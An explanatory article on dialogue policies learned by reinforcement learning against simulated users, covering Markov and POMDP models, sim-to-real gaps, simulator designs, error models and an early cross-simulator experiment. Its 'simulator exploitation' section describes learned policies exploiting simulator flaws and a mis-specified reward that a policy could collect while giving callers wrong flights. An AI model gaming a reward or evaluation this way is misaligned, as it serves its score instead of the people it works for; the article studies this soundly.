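# How dialogue policies trained on statistical user simulators performed with real users

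## Spoken dialogue systems, learned policies and the reason for simulated users

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that carries out a task with a person by voice, such as booking a flight or finding a bus. Each time the person speaks, the program has to choose its next action, such as asking another question, checking something it has heard, reading out a result or ending the call. The rule that makes this choice is called a dialogue policy or dialogue strategy. Designers first wrote these policies by hand. From the late 1990s, researchers began to obtain them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that earn more. This takes a great many conversations, and real calls were too few and too costly, so the learning program came to practise mostly on a simulated user, a second program that answers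 in place of a person.

A policy learned in this way fits the simulated user but may not suit real people. Researchers first met this problem from the late 1990s to the 2010s, with systems far more limited than present ones, and it remains today. Large language models now often play the user in tests of conversational agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of such simulated users. They found that the 31 simulators they compared were too cooperative and made the agents look more successful than they were with people.

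### From speech to dialogue acts

Suppose a caller wants to fly to New York. The dialogue manager, the component that holds the policy, issues the instruction request(destination). A language generator turns this into "Where do you want to go?" and a synthesiser speaks it. The caller answers "To New York". A speech recogniser converts the sound into words, and a language understanding component reduces the words to provide_info(destination = New York). These expressions are dialogue acts, which represent only the intention and content of an utterance. The destination is one of the system's slots, the pieces of information it must obtain before it can search for a flight. The others might be the origin, departure date and departure time.

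The dialogue manager can now confirm the destination in two ways. It can issue confirm(destination = New York), wait for a yes or a no, and then ask for the date. Or it can ask "And on what date do you want to go to New York?", which requests the next slot while repeating the last value. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) calls the first explicit confirmation and the second implicit confirmation. Implicit confirmation saves a turn, but if the recogniser has mistaken "New York" for "Newark", the caller must notice the error and interrupt the questions to correct it. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reports that recognisers still got 15 to 30 per cent of words wrong in public places and in cars.

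A designer might reasonably base the choice on the recogniser's confidence score, with implicit confirmation when the score is high, explicit confirmation when it is low, and a repeat of the question when it is very low. The right thresholds depend on how often callers notice a wrong value and what they do about it. Designers usually built a few alternatives and tried them on subjects, which was slow and tested only the alternatives someone had thought of.

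### Dialogue as a decision process

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, proposed treating dialogue design as an optimisation problem. They modelled dialogue as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward.

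In a flight-booking system, the state records the status of each slot. If every slot is either unknown, known or confirmed, four slots give 3⁴ = 81 states. Storing the actual cities and dates would create too many states to be practical, so designers normally kept only the status. The actions are the system's dialogue acts, such as request(date). The transitions are uncertain because the caller may answer the question, answer a different one or be misheard. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything that matters from earlier in the call. For example, if it doesn't include how often the system has asked for the date, the policy cannot react to a caller who has already given it three times.

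A dialogue policy p assigns an action to every state. A common reward, which Young and colleagues describe, gives +20 for a successful dialogue and −1 for each turn the system takes. The sum of the rewards over a dialogue is its return, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a dialogue might go.

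If γ = 1 and only the system's questions count as actions, a policy that requests four slots and explicitly confirms each one needs eight actions, so a successful dialogue returns 20 − 8 = 12. A policy that confirms implicitly, with one explicit check at the end, needs five actions, so a successful dialogue returns 15. If the two policies succeed with probabilities q₁ and q₂, their expected returns are 20q₁ − 8 and 20q₂ − 5, and the explicit policy is better only if it raises the success rate by more than 15 percentage points. With a reward of +60 for success, the threshold would fall to 5 points. The designer's choice of reward therefore determines much of the outcome in advance, and Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found that most researchers had set these weights "in a fairly ad hoc manner".

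Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy when nobody knows the transition probabilities. The program keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, its current estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action it observes a reward r and a new state s′ and updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

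The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a learning rate that shrinks over time. If an entry is 8, the system's question earns a reward of −1 and the best entry in the new state is 12, then with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 the entry moves to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1 + 12) = 8.3. During training the program sometimes acts at random, often at first and less later, because it can only learn the value of actions it tries. It is guaranteed to end up with the optimal policy only if it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

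So far the state has been something the system can read off. In fact the system knows only what the recogniser reported. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, takes this into account by replacing the single state with a belief state b, a probability for every state the dialogue might be in. After action a and a new observation o, the system revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

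b′(s′) = η P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here η is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the first answer leaves the belief at 0.6 for Newark and 0.4 for New York, and that the caller's second attempt produces a sound four times as likely if the destination is New York than if it is Newark. The belief in New York rises to 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6), or about 0.73. The belief combines evidence from both attempts, whereas a system with a single state would have had to discard one reading or the other. This approach takes a lot of computation because even a moderately sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ states, so researchers reduced the belief to a handful of features and learned the policy on those.

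### Why recorded dialogues were not enough

An obvious source of experience was a corpus of recorded dialogues between people and an existing system. Between 1998 and 2002, several groups learned policies from such corpora without a simulated user. They estimated the probability that action a in state s would lead to state s′ by dividing the number of times it had done so by the number of times the system had taken a in s. They then computed the best policy from these probabilities.

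Schatzmann and colleagues give three reasons why this approach lost ground. One is that corpora were too small for the number of possible dialogue states. They cite a system with about 10⁸⁷ possible states, at a time when a typical annotated corpus held about 10³ dialogues. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because ordinary conversations pass through only a tiny part of such a space and a program can apply what it has learned from one state to similar ones. Frampton and Lemon's survey includes a system by Henderson and colleagues that learned a full policy for a very large state space from a fixed set of dialogues.

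A second reason for simulating users is that a corpus records only what the old system did. If that system always confirmed explicitly, even a larger corpus from it would not show how callers respond to implicit confirmation. The best policy may consist of actions that the corpus lacks. Few real callers would put up with a system that tried out unusual actions, since many of those actions would be unreasonable. In practice, groups that relied on corpora learned which action to take in selected states and used hand-written rules for the rest of the policy.

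The third reason, which the survey calls the principal drawback, is that designers had to choose the states and actions before they could annotate the corpus, and preferably before they recorded it, so that the system could log its transitions during the calls. If they chose badly, for instance by leaving something important out of the state, it was very difficult to change the data afterwards.

Training from scratch on people was hardly more practical. Young and colleagues estimated that standard methods needed around 100,000 dialogues for a real-world system. At three minutes a call, that is 5,000 hours of conversation, much of it with a system that does not yet work. By 2013 they could cite a faster algorithm that had trained a policy in direct interaction with people, but this option did not exist for most of the period.

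Simulation split the task into two stages. In the first, researchers fitted a model of the user to a corpus. The model gives a probability for each possible user act in the light of the conversation so far,

P(uₜ | aₜ, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …),

where uₜ is the user's act at turn t and aₜ the system act that it answers. A simulated user draws its replies from this distribution. It normally works with dialogue acts and produces no sound, so a second component, the error model, has to corrupt the acts in the way that speech recognition would, turning New York into Newark every so often. In the second stage the dialogue manager talks to the simulated user, as many times as necessary, and improves its policy by Q-learning or a similar algorithm. It can try actions that the old system never took, and if the designers later want different states or actions, they can train again without collecting a new corpus.

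Training with a simulated user moves the gap in the evidence from the policy to the user model. If the corpus contains no answers to implicit confirmations, the simulated user will still produce one, but it will be an extrapolation or a guess by the programmer. Simulation was attractive chiefly because it let the policy explore conversations beyond the recorded dialogues, but these are the conversations where the simulated user's behaviour is based on the least data.

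### Three senses of the sim-to-real gap

Let J_u(p) be the expected return of policy p with users u, so that J_sim(p) is its expected return with a simulated user and J_real(p) is its expected return with people. The term "sim-to-real gap" can mean three things.

The level gap is J_sim(p) − J_real(p), the amount by which simulation overstates the performance of one given policy. A ranking error occurs when, of two policies, the one with the higher return in simulation has the lower return with people. The training loss compares two ways of obtaining a policy. If p_real is the best policy trained on people and p_sim the policy trained in simulation, it is

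J_real(p_real) − J_real(p_sim).

Both terms are returns with real users, and the score that p_sim reached in simulation does not enter.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Of three policies, one confirms explicitly, one confirms implicitly, and one mixes the two depending on the recogniser's confidence. Their expected returns are as follows.

| Policy | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
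|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Implicit | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Mixed | 11 | 16 | 7 |

Simulator A overstates every policy's return by 5 points, perhaps because its error model is too mild, so it forecasts performance poorly. But it ranks the three policies correctly, so training on it selects the mixed policy, as training on people would have, and the training loss is zero. Training on simulator B selects the explicit policy, and the simulator correctly predicts that policy's return of 8 with people. The mixed policy would have returned 11, so training on simulator B loses 3 points. Anyone who tested only the explicit policy would miss this loss and conclude that the simulator was excellent.

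Theoretical work on simulation outside dialogue supports the distinction. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) state the condition under which the best policy in simulation is also the best in reality: in every state, the same action must have the highest long-run value in both, though the values themselves can differ. An inaccurate simulator can meet this condition, and one built for predictive accuracy can fail it, because it may be accurate on average but wrong about the features that determine a decision. They illustrate their method only on simple simulated problems, so how often user simulators met the condition has to be determined empirically.

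Each sense calls for a different experiment. Measuring the level gap takes one policy and both kinds of user, a ranking error takes at least two policies, and the training loss takes a policy trained on people, which made it by far the most expensive to measure. The training loss can also be negative, because p_real is not necessarily the best possible policy. A policy trained on a few hundred real calls may well be worse than one trained on 100,000 simulated ones.

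J_real depends on who the users are. Most trials used recruited subjects, who carry out set tasks because someone has paid or asked them to. Others used live callers, who have their own reasons for calling. Young and colleagues warn that artificial goals bias the results, so a policy may show one gap with recruited subjects and another with live callers. Trials also often report success rates or satisfaction ratings instead of return. The same three definitions apply to these scores, though the answers may differ between scores.

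### Simulator exploitation

A level gap can arise because the simulated conversations are easier for every policy, as with simulator A. Simulator exploitation is narrower. It is learned behaviour that earns reward only because the simulated user differs from people. Suppose a simulated user nearly always corrects a wrong value in an implicit confirmation. In simulation, the implicit policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the explicit one 95 per cent, which by the earlier formulas gives returns of 13 and 11 (ignoring the extra turns for corrections). Training therefore settles on implicit confirmation, which relies on the user to correct errors. If people often let the wrong value pass, the success rates with them might be 60 and 90 per cent, giving returns of 7 and 10, and the explicit policy would be better.

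Young and colleagues regarded this as a regular hazard. They wrote that POMDP training is "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator", and that a policy with very high scores on its own simulator could then do poorly in field trials. Training can favour overrated policies even when the simulator's scores are right on average. Suppose two policies would each earn 10 with people, and the simulator's score for each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal chance. Training keeps whichever policy scores higher. That score is 12 in three cases out of four and 8 in the other, so on average it is 11. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the robotics version of this effect the simulation optimisation bias and prove that it is never negative. Their proof covers simulators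 whose physical parameters vary at random around the truth. A user simulator's errors can all run in the same direction, for instance if its simulated users are too patient or cooperative, and the bias then adds to scores that are already too high.

Training can also produce a worse policy without exploiting the simulator's errors, if the simulator undervalues a better policy. Simulator B undervalued the mixed policy, so training chose the explicit policy, whose score of 8 points was not inflated.

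A policy can also score well and serve people badly because the reward is wrong, and a better simulated user would not fix that. According to Frampton and Lemon, the flight-information system of Levin and colleagues counted a dialogue as successful if the system presented any data at all. This rule was harmless in Levin's simulation, which had no recognition errors, so the data always matched the request. In a system that makes recognition errors, a policy could skip every confirmation, read out flights to the wrong city and still collect its full reward, whether the user was real or simulated. Researchers can distinguish this fault from dependence on the simulator by keeping the reward function fixed and replacing the simulated users with people. If the return collapses, the policy depended on the simulator. The reward is at fault if the return holds up but callers don't get the flights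 they asked for.

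## Building a simulated user: n-gram, goal-based and agenda-based models

The full user model P(uₜ | aₜ, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …) depends on the whole conversation so far. A corpus of a thousand dialogues is too small to estimate it, because almost every conversation of more than a few turns is unique. Every practical simulated user therefore leaves something out, and each omission is an assumption about people that a learning program may exploit.

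### Replies to the last system act

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical model of this kind in 1997. They cut the history down to the system's last act:

P(uₜ | aₜ)

This is a bigram model, a term from language modelling for a model of adjacent pairs. In principle, its probabilities come from counts in a corpus, such as how often users answered request(date) with provide_info(date). The model has nothing specific to flights or trains, so it can be used for any task.

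The simulated user keeps no record of what it has said. Pietquin's 2006 paper, *Consistent Goal-Directed User Model for Realisitc Man-Machine Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue Simulation*, gives an example from train booking. The simulated user first asks to travel from Brussels to Paris. When the system tries to confirm this, the simulated user says it wants to leave from Paris, then agrees that it is travelling from Paris to Paris.

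A learning program can exploit the bigram model's lack of memory. In one invented corpus, the system asks once per call for the travel date. Half the callers know their date and would give it whenever asked, and the other half have not decided and would never give one. The bigram model puts the chance of an answer at one half for every request, so a policy that asks up to four times obtains a date in 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94 per cent, of simulated calls. With real callers it would obtain one in 50 per cent. In their survey, Schatzmann and colleagues say more generally that models of this period reproduced the overall spread of behaviour in a corpus but did not allow for traits that stay fixed within a call, such as expertise.

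The bigram model was not originally fitted to real dialogues. In 2005, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young fitted it to 697 dialogues from the travel-booking systems of the DARPA Communicator project (*Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*). The original model treats "from London" and "from Boston" as different acts with separate probabilities, and the corpus was too small to estimate so many. So they had the model choose only the type of act and the slot, and took the value from a goal drawn at random at the start of each dialogue.

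The other change was to read P(u | a) as the probability that the reply contains u if the system's turn contains a. A system may apologise, confirm a city and ask for a date in one turn, and the bigram model has no rule for combining these acts. Under the new reading, each system act triggers its own reply, although people often give no separate answer to an apology or an implicit confirmation, so the simulated user produced far too many acts per turn. With such a user, a policy could ask all its questions in one turn, collect the answers together and incur the turn penalty only once.

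Levin, Eckert and Pieraccini themselves restricted the model to sensible pairs of act and reply. For a request for slot Sᵢ, their parameters are

P(provide Sᵢ | request Sᵢ) and P(n | request Sᵢ),

the probability that the user supplies the slot and the distribution of the number n of further slots it volunteers. Other parameters cover greetings, confirmations and relaxation prompts, which ask for instance whether the caller would consider another airline. Every remaining pair has probability zero, so the simulated user can no longer answer "On what date?" with "yes". Levin's group estimated a small subset of the parameters from ATIS, a corpus of spoken flight enquiries, and chose the rest by common sense.

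The Levin model depends on the form of dialogue it was designed for. The Communicator systems never issued relaxation prompts but spent much of their time on confirmations, so Schatzmann and colleagues had to add parameters such as P(yes | explicit_confirm Sᵢ) to fit the model. This probability is the same whether the value being confirmed is right or wrong. An explicit confirmation therefore takes a turn without providing any information about whether the value is correct, and a policy trained on such a user would undervalue confirmations.

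The model probably makes open questions look more useful than they are. According to the survey, direct questions tend to produce short answers, which recognisers handle better. Levin's original simulation had no recognition errors, so a policy could invite the caller to talk freely and collect the additional slots without a higher risk of misrecognition.

Neither design represents a user losing patience. For their comparison, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young added a hang-up act to the end of every dialogue so that the models could learn when callers leave. But a model that conditions only on the last system act assigns the same probability of a hang-up to the fifth request for a date as to the first. Simulated users based on the Levin model completed flight bookings more often than real callers and took longer to do so, perhaps because they were too patient.

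### Longer histories and weighted features

One remedy is to use a longer dialogue history. Also in 2005, Georgila, Henderson and Lemon, in *Learning User Simulations for Information State Update Dialogue Systems*, built n-gram simulators with n from 2 to 5. An n-gram model conditions the next user act on the previous n − 1 acts by either the system or the user, and falls back on a shorter history if the corpus contains no match. Each act paired a speech act with a task, such as provide_info with depart_date, but didn't include the date itself. The model chose among 48 of these acts, and all its probabilities came from counts in the same 697 dialogues.

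System turns often consisted of several acts, so the system's latest turn takes up much of the added history. Georgila and colleagues calculated that a bigram covers only 37 per cent of the runs of system acts in the corpus, while a 4-gram covers 88 per cent. After an apology, a confirmation and a question, a 4-gram has no room left for what the caller said before. The data are also sparse. With 48 user acts and 70 system acts, three preceding acts can form 118³, or about 1.6 million, different contexts, but the corpus contained 51,309 dialogue states. A policy that learns against an n-gram user can still repeat a question at no risk once the first attempt has dropped out of the window.

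Their other model takes in the entire history in compressed form. It describes the dialogue state s by a vector f(s) of about 290 features. Most of these are 1 if something is true of the dialogue (the destination slot has a value, for example) and 0 if it is not, and a few are numerical, such as the word error rate of the last utterance. Each user act u has a vector of weights w_u, and

P(u | s) = exp(f(s) · w_u) / Σᵥ exp(f(s) · w_v),

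where the sum runs over all user acts v. The product f(s) · w_u adds up the weights of the features present, which gives the act a score, and the rest of the formula turns the scores into probabilities. An act whose score is 1.1 higher than another's is about three times as likely. The designers choose the features and a learning procedure fits the weights to the corpus. On unseen dialogues this linear feature model was on average as uncertain as if it had 2.08 equally likely acts to choose from, compared with 3.58 for the best n-gram.

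Since similar states share features, the model can produce a reply in states that never occurred in the corpus. It extrapolates using a formula in which each feature changes the ratio between the probabilities of two acts by the same factor in every context. The model therefore cannot represent callers who put up with a repeated question in a smooth call but hang up over it in a bad one, unless somebody adds a feature for a repeated question in a bad call.

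The history features record whether something has happened, not how often. A second and a fifth request for the date therefore leave the same features on, so a policy can keep asking without the irritation that repetition causes in people. The simulated users of Georgila and colleagues also performed only one act per turn, which tends to undervalue open questions.

Neither model includes a user goal, because the Communicator corpus annotations did not record what callers wanted. For their tests, Georgila and colleagues simulated only users booking a single-leg flight, so every simulated user had the same four slots to fill.

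### Simulated users with a goal

Scheffler and Young had already addressed the problem of simulated users asking to travel from Paris to Paris, in work published from 1999 onwards. Their simulated user starts each dialogue with a goal, a table that lists each slot with its value and status. A network maps out in advance every path the user can take through the dialogue. The user's choice is random at some nodes and depends on the goal at others. In a cinema-booking example from the survey by Schatzmann and colleagues, a random choice first determines whether the user mumbles something incomprehensible. If not, the goal determines whether the user asks for a list of films or for the times of a showing.

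Scheffler and Young estimated the probabilities at the random nodes from data and wrote the network by hand, though they automated part of this work using a prototype of the dialogue system. The resulting simulated user is consistent but tied to one task. It can follow only the paths in the network, so a policy that does well on all of them in training may still have no sensible response when a real person asks for help or changes the subject.

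Pietquin combined an explicit goal with the Levin model, which removed the need for a network. He wrote the user's behaviour as a product of three parts. If we leave out background noise and the system's internal state, it is

P(u, g, k | a) = P(k | a) P(g | k) P(u | g, k, a),

where a is the system's act, k the user's knowledge, g the goal and u the reply. The system's act first updates the knowledge, the new knowledge may modify the goal, and the reply depends on both.

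His example is a form with five slots for a train ticket. The goal is to travel from Brussels to Paris in business class, leaving at 8.30 and arriving at one o'clock. Each value also has a priority. The two cities and the arrival time are important to the user and the other two values are not, so if the system proposes another departure time, the user is more likely to accept. The knowledge consists of one counter per slot, which goes up each time the system asks about that slot. Pietquin tested the user against a system that chose its acts at random. When the system proposed a later arrival, the user refused, and when the counter for the destination reached three, it hung up. (In the printed dialogue it also confirms Brussels as its destination, which looks like a slip in turning the acts into sentences.)

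The counters give the simulated user a memory and a crude form of annoyance, which a policy could learn to avoid provoking, but they count questions separately for each slot. If the chance of hanging up depends only on the current slot's counter, a second question about a slot is just as likely to make the user hang up whether it is the second question of the call or the tenth. A policy can then keep the risk of each further question low by spreading its questions evenly across slots, whereas a real person's patience probably depends on the length of the whole conversation.

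The main difficulty was finding values for the probabilities. Pietquin wrote that experts had to supply some because there was too little suitable data, while the survey reports that he chose all of them by hand. Even the Communicator dialogues did not contain enough examples for every possible goal. In their comparison, Schatzmann and colleagues therefore reduced the goal to a few yes-or-no properties, such as whether it includes a given slot and whether the user has already given that slot's value.

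They also had to infer the callers' goals from what the callers said. If someone first asked for Boston and later for Chicago, the procedure kept Chicago. A caller who changed their mind, perhaps because the system had no suitable flight, was therefore recorded as having wanted Chicago all along. This removes the evidence of how a system's offers change what people want, and the models then treat goals as fixed. Real callers often start with a vague idea, such as a cheap flight to Madrid around Christmas, and settle the details as they hear the options. A policy gains nothing by presenting alternatives to a simulated user whose goal never changes, so training can pass over a policy that real callers would have preferred.

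### The agenda-based simulator

All these designs need dialogues from the task, or at least a good idea of how they would go. A group building a new system often has none. It can record some with a hand-written prototype, or it can have a person play the part of the system, but this is often slow and may produce conversations more like those between two people. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues proposed a simulated user for this situation in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. It has so few parameters that a designer can set them by hand, and later work in Cambridge built on it.

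The state of the simulated user has two parts, a goal G and an agenda A. The goal consists of constraints C, which describe the place to look for, and requests R, which list the details to ask about. The agenda is a stack of the user's pending dialogue acts, with the most urgent on top. At the start of a dialogue, the program draws a goal at random from the system's database. It turns every constraint into an inform act and every request into a request act, and places a bye act at the bottom of the stack.

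The simulated user replies by popping the top n acts off the stack. The number n is random and represents how much initiative the user takes. Any distribution that favours small numbers will do for a first version.

When the system speaks, the program updates the goal and then the agenda. It fills a request slot if the system has supplied the information and the place meets the constraints. It may add a constraint, change one (to "don't care", for example) or leave them alone, with probabilities that depend on simple yes-or-no conditions such as whether the system has just reported that nothing matches. Each item in the system's act then pushes one new act onto the stack. If a₁, …, a_M are the items and pᵢ is the act that item i pushes, then

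P(p₁, …, p_M | a, G) = P(p₁ | a₁, G) × … × P(p_M | a_M, G).

Each push depends only on one item and the goal, which keeps the number of parameters small. An item that calls for no reaction pushes a null act. A final clean-up deletes null acts, duplicates and requests for information the user already has.

Suppose the constraints are type = restaurant, food = Chinese and area = west, and the user wants the name and address. The table shows the agenda each time the simulated user has to reply, with the top of the stack on the left.

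| Turn | Agenda after the system has spoken | Acts popped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | inform(type = restaurant), inform(food = Chinese), inform(area = west), request(name), request(addr), bye() | inform(type = restaurant), inform(food = Chinese) |
| 2 | negate(food = Chinese), inform(price = cheap), inform(area = west), request(name), request(addr), bye() | negate(food = Chinese) |
| 3 | inform(area = west), inform(price = cheap), request(name), request(addr), bye() | inform(area = west), inform(price = cheap) |
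| 4 | request(addr), bye() | request(addr) |

After the system's greeting, n is 2 and the user asks for a Chinese restaurant. The error model changes "Chinese" to "Japanese", so the system answers "A Japanese restaurant. In what price range?" The first part of this reply contradicts the user's goal, so the simulator pushes negate(food = Chinese), meaning "No, Chinese", onto the agenda. In the second part, the system asks about a slot that is not in the goal. The simulator adds price = cheap to the goal and puts the corresponding inform act below the correction, which is more urgent. This time n is 1, so the user only corrects the food, and the inform act for the price stays on the agenda.

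The system now says "Chinese. In which part of town?" "Chinese" is correct, so it pushes a null act, which the clean-up deletes. The question pushes inform(area = west) to the top, and the clean-up removes the older copy further down. Because n is 2, the user gives both the area and the price it had held back. In the fourth turn, the system offers a restaurant that meets every constraint. The restaurant's name fills the first request slot, request(name) is removed from the stack, and the user asks for the address. Once the user has the address, only bye() remains on the stack.

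The simulated user recovered easily from the error because a hand-written rule made it notice the wrong value at once and correct it. Schatzmann and colleagues give three examples of acts that a contradiction might push onto the agenda: negate(), inform() with the right value and deny() with both values. All three correct the mistake. The formula would also allow a null act, representing a caller who lets the error pass, but the designer has to decide without data how often that happens. If simulated callers never let an error pass, implicit confirmation is much safer in simulation than on the telephone.

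The stack also keeps the simulated user from forgetting questions. If the system asks five questions in one turn, the user pushes five answers onto the stack and eventually gives them all without being asked again. Because bye() sits at the bottom, a user that follows only these rules stays until it has finished, however slow the policy is, though the policy loses a point for each turn.

### Estimating the agenda's parameters

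Once people had used a system, its designers could replace the guesses with estimates. The agenda makes this awkward because it holds what callers still intend to say, and a corpus shows only what they said. The Cambridge group first treated the agenda as a hidden variable and estimated its probabilities with a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Keizer, Gašić and colleagues write in *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation* that this approach did not extend easily to dialogues in which users change their goal halfway through.

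A method published in 2010 keeps most of the simulator as hand-written rules and estimates parameters only for the choices the rules leave open. These choices occur at 23 decision points and have 27 parameters in all. At one point, the system has offered a suitable restaurant, and the simulated user either accepts it and asks for the telephone number or changes its goal. At another, the simulated user has begun to state a constraint and repeatedly decides whether to add one more.

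The estimation starts with all options equally likely. A set of rules first infers the caller's goal from the recorded dialogue. The program then gives the simulated user each recorded system act and lets it reply many times over. Whenever a simulated reply matches what the person said, the program counts the decisions that led to it. If c(i, j) is the count for option j at decision point i, the estimate is

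θ(i, j) = c(i, j) / Σⱼ c(i, j).

If callers accepted the restaurant in 30 matching replies and changed their goal in 10, the probability of accepting is 0.75. For repeated decisions, the probability of stopping is one divided by the average number of decisions. If callers stopped at the first, first, second and fourth opportunity, the average is 2 and the probability is 0.5.

The method can learn only from replies that the hand-written rules can produce. Keizer and colleagues could match 59 per cent of the 4,479 user turns in the training data, which came from 541 dialogues. A stricter version, which abandoned a dialogue at the first turn it could not match, matched 33 per cent. The estimated probabilities are therefore realistic within the range of behaviour that the programmers had foreseen, but about two in five real user turns fall outside that range. The stricter version also drops everything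 after the first unmatched turn, which may well be where the difficult parts of a conversation are.

### Error models

A policy trained with a simulated user that produces perfect dialogue acts would learn never to check anything. To produce realistic errors, a few groups played recorded utterances to a real speech recogniser, but this method needs recordings of everything the user might say and works only with that recogniser. Most researchers instead altered the dialogue acts directly to simulate the effects of noise. Pietquin argued that this was detailed enough because a policy deals only with acts, and that one error model could cover mistakes in both recognition and language understanding.

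The simplest method needs no separate error model. For their comparison, Schatzmann and colleagues trained the user models on what the recogniser had reported rather than what the callers had said, so each model represented the caller and the recogniser together. This saves work, but researchers cannot change the noise level without changing the simulated user. The models also reproduced errors poorly, since acts that the system could not interpret were much rarer in the simulated dialogues than in the real ones.

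Georgila and colleagues modelled recognition errors separately from the user's choice of act. The Communicator corpus had no confidence scores, so they compared the recogniser's output with transcripts and calculated a word error rate for each utterance. About 70 per cent of utterances had no errors, and 10 per cent had an error rate of 100 per cent. During simulation, the program drew an error rate for each user act from this distribution. Keizer and colleagues used a hand-written model that turned each act into a list of several possible acts, as a recogniser does when its confidence is low, and they could set the error rate anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent.

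The confidence scores matter as much as the errors, because the policy uses them to decide what to confirm. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young drew their scores at random from a uniform distribution. This did little harm because their dialogue manager had fixed rules, but a policy trained with these scores would have learned to ignore them, because they carried no information.

Simulated scores that are too informative cause the opposite problem, leading the policy to accept too many wrong values. Suppose that, both in simulation and in real use, 20 per cent of recognised values are wrong and 90 per cent of the correct ones get a high score. If the error model gives a high score to 30 per cent of the wrong values, the share of errors among high-scoring values is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.72), or 8 per cent. If the real recogniser gives a high score to 60 per cent of them, the share is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72),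 or 14 per cent. If a policy learned in simulation to accept high-scoring values without confirmation, the share of errors among those values would be nearly twice what it was in training.

Speech recognition errors on the telephone also come in clusters. If a recogniser gets a word wrong because of a caller's accent, it will probably do so again when the caller repeats it. An error model that corrupts each act independently with a probability of 20 per cent gets the same value wrong twice in a row in only 4 per cent of cases, so repeating the question seems a reliable way to correct errors.

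### The designs compared

The table describes the simulated users but leaves out their error models. For each design, the last column gives an assumption about people that a learning policy could exploit.

| Design | Source of parameters | Consistency of goal | Exposed assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Corpus counts in principle; its inventors did not fit it to real dialogues | None | A repeated question has the same chance of an answer every time |
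| Levin | A few from a corpus, the rest by hand | None | Callers volunteer extra information at no cost in recognition errors |
| n-gram | Corpus counts | None | Callers are unaffected by anything before the last few acts |
| Linear feature | Features by hand, weights from a corpus | None | A fifth request annoys callers no more than a second |
| Scheffler and Young | Network largely by hand, random choices from data | Fixed goal | Callers stay on the paths the designer has mapped |
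| Pietquin | Largely by hand | Explicit goal with priorities | Patience depends on questions per slot and not on the length of the call |
| Agenda, set by hand | By hand | Explicit goal that changes only by rule | Callers correct every error, forget nothing and stay to the end |
| Agenda, estimated | Rules by hand, 27 parameters from data | Explicit goal that changes only by rule | Callers do only what the rules allow |

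## Inspecting a learned policy for behaviour that only the simulator rewards

By 2005, several groups had shown that a policy trained on a simulated user could outscore a hand-written one. They usually tested the policy on the same simulated user, so a policy that depended on that user's peculiarities would still have scored well. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues objected that this amounts to testing a model on its training data. They trained policies on three different simulated users, tested each policy on all three, and examined what the policies did.

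### One booking task, three simulated users

The experiment used the 697 dialogues of the Communicator corpus, in which 97 people booked flights, hotels and rental cars by telephone. The four systems they spoke to, built by AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon University and SRI, led the conversation most of the time. Schatzmann and colleagues fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models to these calls, again using the recogniser's output.

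The learning program had to book a single flight. Each of its four slots (origin, destination, date and time) could be unknown, known or confirmed, giving 81 states as in the earlier example. In each turn, the system had four choices for each slot: request it, confirm it implicitly, confirm it explicitly or leave it out. This allowed 4⁴ = 256 combinations. The researchers removed the empty turn and added hanging up, so there were still 256 actions, and 81 × 256 = 20,736 state-action pairs.

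Three rules made the problem much smaller. The system could not confirm an unknown slot, request a known one or mention a confirmed one. This left two options for an unknown slot, three for a known slot and one for a confirmed slot, so the four slots gave (2 + 3 + 1)⁴ = 1,296 permitted state-action pairs. The system still had to learn how many slots to address in one turn, when to confirm them, and whether to confirm implicitly or explicitly.

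The reward was the usual +20 for success and −1 for each system turn, however many questions the turn contained. Success meant a booking with all four slots filled and confirmed. The program trained with Q-learning, using a discount factor of 0.9, for 100,000 dialogues with each simulated user. The policies did not change when the researchers extended training to a million dialogues, so the faults they found were not due to too little training.

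### The scores

For testing, Schatzmann and colleagues used a score that gives credit for partial success, with 25 points for each filled slot, another 25 for each confirmed slot, and −1 for each system action. Frampton (2008), in *Using Dialogue Acts in dialogue strategy learning*, puts the maximum at 197, for a call in which the system's only three actions are to prompt the caller, confirm everything at once and search the database.

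The researchers had to use the same score for the hand-coded Communicator systems, whose callers often wanted a hotel or a car as well. They therefore scored only the part of each recorded call before the first flight offer and excluded trips with several legs, which left 643 dialogues.

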